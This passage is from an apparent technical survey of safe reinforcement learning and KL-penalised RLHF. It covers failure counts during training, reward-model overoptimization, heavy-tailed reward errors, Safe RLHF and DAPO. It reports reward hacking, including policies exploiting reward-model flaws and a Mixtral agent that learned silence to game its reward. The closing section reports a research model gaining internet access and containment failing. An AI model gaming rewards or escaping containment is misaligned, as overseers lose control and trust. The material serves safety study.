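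The safety critic reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to half, with similar or better rewards. CPO also brought its average failure rate close to zero, but much later in training. Two methods with equally safe final policies can therefore cause very different numbers of failures during training. Each task had only four runs, so the evidence for the size of the difference is limited.

Quite a few failures occurred even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted probability of failure to zero, because the critic is inaccurate early in training. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Their theorem does not rule out these failures, since it adds CPO's error term of 1,400 × ε (with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99) to the permitted probability. The resulting bound on the probability of failure exceeds 100 per cent once ε is above about 0.0007, unless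 the critic overestimates the danger by enough to compensate.

Penalty methods also look different when violations are counted over all of training. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated benchmark tasks, measures violation as the average excess over the cost limit across all of training, divided by the limit. P3O, a penalty method, learned faster than two Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks but had the largest violation on seven. On one task involving a humanoid robot, its average excess was larger than the limit itself. Each result is an average over ten runs.

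These results conflict with those in *Embedding Safety into RL*, where P3O had the lowest excess cost during training. The two studies used different tasks and implementations, and either difference could explain the conflict. A method's record of violations may therefore not carry over to a new robot.

Some published violation counts also leave out the most dangerous part of learning. Belouadah and colleagues, for example, exclude the early epochs. *CAPSULE* reports violations in ten test episodes after each update, not in the episodes the agent learned from. Both are reasonable ways to compare policies, but neither gives the number of accidents a physical robot would have had.

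Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that if the permitted probability of failure falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, total failures grow no faster than about the square root of the training time. At that rate, a robot with 20 failures in its first 1,000 episodes could have about 200 after 100,000 episodes. Failures become rarer but never stop. In the researchers' experiments, a stricter limit also slowed the agent's learning.

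## Update limits in the training of language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often combine two limits on policy updates. PPO's clipping discourages large changes from the previous policy. Small updates can still add up to a large change, so a penalty on KL divergence from a fixed reference model discourages large cumulative changes.

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete response. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model sometimes gives high scores to responses that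 people would dislike, and training makes those responses more common.

### A moving limit and a fixed one

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the PPO variant that the *DAPO* (2025) training recipe builds on, limits updates with both clipping and a KL penalty. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and calculates advantages by comparing their rewards. If 4 of 16 answers to a maths problem are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the correct answers have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. GRPO applies PPO's clipping to each token and subtracts a penalty, β × KL(π‖π_ref), from the objective. The *reference model*, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

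Clipping does not limit total drift, because each batch comes from a newer policy. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and a positive advantage in every batch. If each batch raises its probability by 20 per cent, the usual clipping limit, the token can become certain within 76 batches.

The KL penalty compares the policy with the same reference model throughout training. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is measured over the whole response. The reference model's own penalty is zero, so another policy can beat it on the full objective only if the penalty, β × KL, is smaller than the reward gained, which is at most 1. With β = 0.1, every policy that beats the reference is within 10 *nats* (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) of it, however long training lasts. A noisy update can still move the policy past this limit, but the penalty then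 pulls it back.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far the policy drifted from its initial version during PPO training without a KL penalty. The divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it would if each step moved the policy in a similar direction. PPO's limit on each update slowed this growth but did not cap the total divergence.

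### The optimum of reward minus β times KL

The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple formula. Treat a whole response y as a single action with reward R(y). The objective is

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Since R(y) equals β ln e^(R(y)/β), the two sums combine into

−β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β)) ].

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) over all responses, and define

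π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π*, so the optimum is π*, the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reaches the same result by treating the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence.

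In the next table, the reference model gives a plain answer 89.9 per cent of the time, a better answer 10 per cent of the time and an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model 0.1 per cent of the time. The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 3 respectively. People would score the better answer 1 and the other two 0, so the true average score equals the probability of the better answer.

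| β | Plain | Better | Exploiting | Average reward-model score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 23% | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3% | 96% | 2.9 | 6.5 |

As the penalty weakens, the reward model's score keeps increasing, while the true score rises from 0.10 to 0.36 and then falls to 0.03. At β = 0.5, which gives the highest true score in the table, one response in five already exploits the flaw.

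### The price of a rare behaviour

Suppose the reference model shows some behaviour in one episode in a million. The way to make it certain with the least divergence from the reference model is to keep only the episodes that contain it, in their original proportions. Each of these episodes becomes a million times as likely, so the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, for the whole episode, whatever its length. In a response of 1,000 tokens, that averages 0.014 nats per token. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.69, so the change increases the penalised reward if the behaviour raises the reward by more than 0.69.

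Making the behaviour merely common requires a much smaller KL divergence. Raising its frequency from one episode in a million to one in a hundred, a 10,000-fold increase, requires 0.08 nats.

The penalty completely prevents only outputs to which the reference model assigns zero probability, because producing them would make the divergence infinite. A language model assigns every possible token at least a tiny probability, so there are no such outputs.

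### Reward against divergence

Gao and colleagues studied how a policy's true performance changes as it moves away from its starting point. Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation, but later work still builds on the result. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of those labels. They then trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to raise a proxy's score, and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the 6-billion-parameter model.

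The true score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curve

true score = d (a − b ln d)

fitted the reinforcement learning runs well, where a and b depend on the reward model. According to this formula, if the score peaks at 20 nats, the whole gain has gone by about 148 nats, because the curve returns to zero at e² ≈ 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one.

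In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding an explicit KL penalty did not improve the true score at any given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who uses a penalty still has to know where to stop, and can't judge this from the reward model's score because that score keeps rising.

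A divergence limit, measured in nats, that is safe for one method may also be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses produces a divergence of only about 10 nats, while reinforcement learning required far more divergence for a similar improvement.

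*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar curve fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the divergence at which true reward starts to fall must depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from, so a KL budget should depend on that number too.

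### Rare but enormous errors

The exploiting answer in the table above scored only 3. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens if a reward model's errors can be arbitrarily large. The paper writes the reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and calls a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

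If the reward is heavy-tailed, there is provably a policy with an average reward as high as one likes and a divergence from the reference model as close to zero as one likes. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x² under the reference model. A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a million responses. A policy that raises this to once in a hundred increases the average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of 0.08 nats. A policy that produces rewards above a million needs them only once in 100,000 responses for the same gain, and its divergence is only 0.00015 nats. Nearly all its responses are the same as before, so the average true value hardly changes.

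This trick fails when rewards are light-tailed. If rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, making a reward above 1,000 occur once in a hundred responses would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

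They then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses written by a chat model looked approximately normally distributed. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best sequence in 1 per cent of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence.

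This is fairly good evidence that those two reward models did not have the problem. It does not show that the KL penalty made training on them safe, because the positive theorem assumes that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues say that real errors seem to violate this assumption. The catastrophic policies are also only one of many families of high-reward policies, and training may never find them. A developer can rule them out by using a bounded reward, but this does not increase the 13.8 nats of KL divergence needed to produce a rare behaviour.

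### When the reference is itself a learned model

A reference model is usually trained to imitate human text, but a policy that stays close to the model can still be far from the people it imitates. Suppose people never take some action and the model gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

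Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this gap grows more dangerous as agents become more capable. They study an idealised imitator that weights every computable explanation of its data, favouring simpler ones. In an unprecedented situation, this imitator still gives some probability to people switching to a simple new behaviour. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, its weight is about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million, and a reward-maximising agent can make the switch with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 13.9 nats. Their theorem bounds the KL divergence needed for near-optimal behaviour, and the bound does not depend on the length of the episode or directly on the amount of training data. More data affect it only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, which happens extremely slowly.

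The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. In each 256-token episode, their agent played a teacher in a conversation and unmodified Mixtral played the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak to matter once the agent found a high reward or too strong for the agent to learn. They then built a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats of total divergence per episode into the policy.

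With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. Its silence made an empty reply from the student likely, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and continuing the pattern added almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the unmodified model's transcripts beat the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent of cases and the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent.

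When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes but kept the same total limits, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the divergence per token had fallen. They therefore advise developers to watch total divergence. The experiment is small, with three agents at each limit after they discarded one that had learned too little, and they acknowledge that current systems were too weak to show the failure their theorem describes. Still, it shows that behaviour can change conspicuously within a limit of 10 nats.

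They propose changing the reference policy rather than the distance measure. A limit of 0.05 on total variation would let an agent do something disastrous in 5 per cent of episodes even if a perfectly trusted policy never did it, whereas any finite KL limit forbids it. The new reference is a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. If one plausible model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the imitator uses 0.7 and 0.1 and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. With high probability, a policy close to this imitator is also close to the demonstrator, but nobody yet has a practical way to compute the imitator.

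### Safe RLHF

A KL penalty discourages all departures from the reference model, whether or not they are harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a separate limit on harm. Crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and their labels are used to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model whose output is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The method still uses a KL term to keep the policy near the reference (*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 2025).

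Dai and colleagues first require that no response to any prompt have a positive cost. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this, they limit the average cost instead and adjust a Lagrange multiplier during PPO training. Harmless responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero.

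The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. On their test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts that had successfully provoked harmful answers, so the fall reflects new data as well as the cost limit. A comparison with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, isolates the multiplier's effect better. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the best intermediate weights performed worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations.

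Safe RLHF's limit depends on the accuracy of its cost model, which in its final version misjudged whether a response was safe about one time in seven. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and proposes a version that should meet it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its response.

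### Recipes without a reference model

Some recent recipes for reasoning models drop the fixed reference model. DAPO, which ByteDance and several universities published in March 2025, removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. It justifies removing the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. This explains why a penalty might slow learning, but it is not evidence that the movement is harmless.

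The reward provides a stronger argument for dropping the KL penalty. DAPO trains on maths problems with known answers and gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with an additional penalty for excessive length. There is no learned reward model to exploit, and the reward is bounded, so enormous reward errors do not arise. However, the reward depends only on correctness and length, so without the KL penalty nothing in the objective preserves the rest of the model's behaviour.

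The looser clip addresses *entropy collapse*, in which the model's responses to a prompt become almost identical early in training. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive to raise it further disappears, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The usual limit therefore mainly holds back rare tokens. Raising it to 1.28 kept the responses more varied. It also lets a token's probability rise from one in a million to 1 in 56 batches instead of 76. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it could push the probabilities of some tokens to zero.

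On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 50 with the full recipe, compared with 30 with plain GRPO. The changes were added one at a time, and loosening the clip raised the score from 36 to 38. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came from discarding prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. No step tested the removal of the KL penalty on its own, and the experiments cover only mathematics, so they do not show whether removing it makes unwanted behaviour more common. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a model without the penalty may drift until its outputs become incoherent or irrelevant.

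*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter maths model, trained with DAPO at upper clipping limits of 1.2 and 1.28. With the tighter limit, the final model's probabilities differed noticeably from the original's at fewer positions in the text, but the differences at those positions were larger.

Other developers have adopted the looser clip. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO in all three reinforcement learning stages, so that a rare success, such as a bug fix that passes every test, can have a large effect on the policy. The looser clip would also amplify a rare way of cheating the tests, if the tests allowed one.

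### Restricting the environment

Developers also limit what a model can reach during training, much as a shield limits a robot's actions. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and that it now trains them without live access. Campbell (2026) had reported the change in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* and linked it to a series of incidents.

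The pause followed a failure of containment, so it provides no evidence about whether clipping or KL penalties work. Cutting a model's connection contains it however far training has moved its policy, provided the model cannot find another way out. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, an earlier incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face had already shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools.
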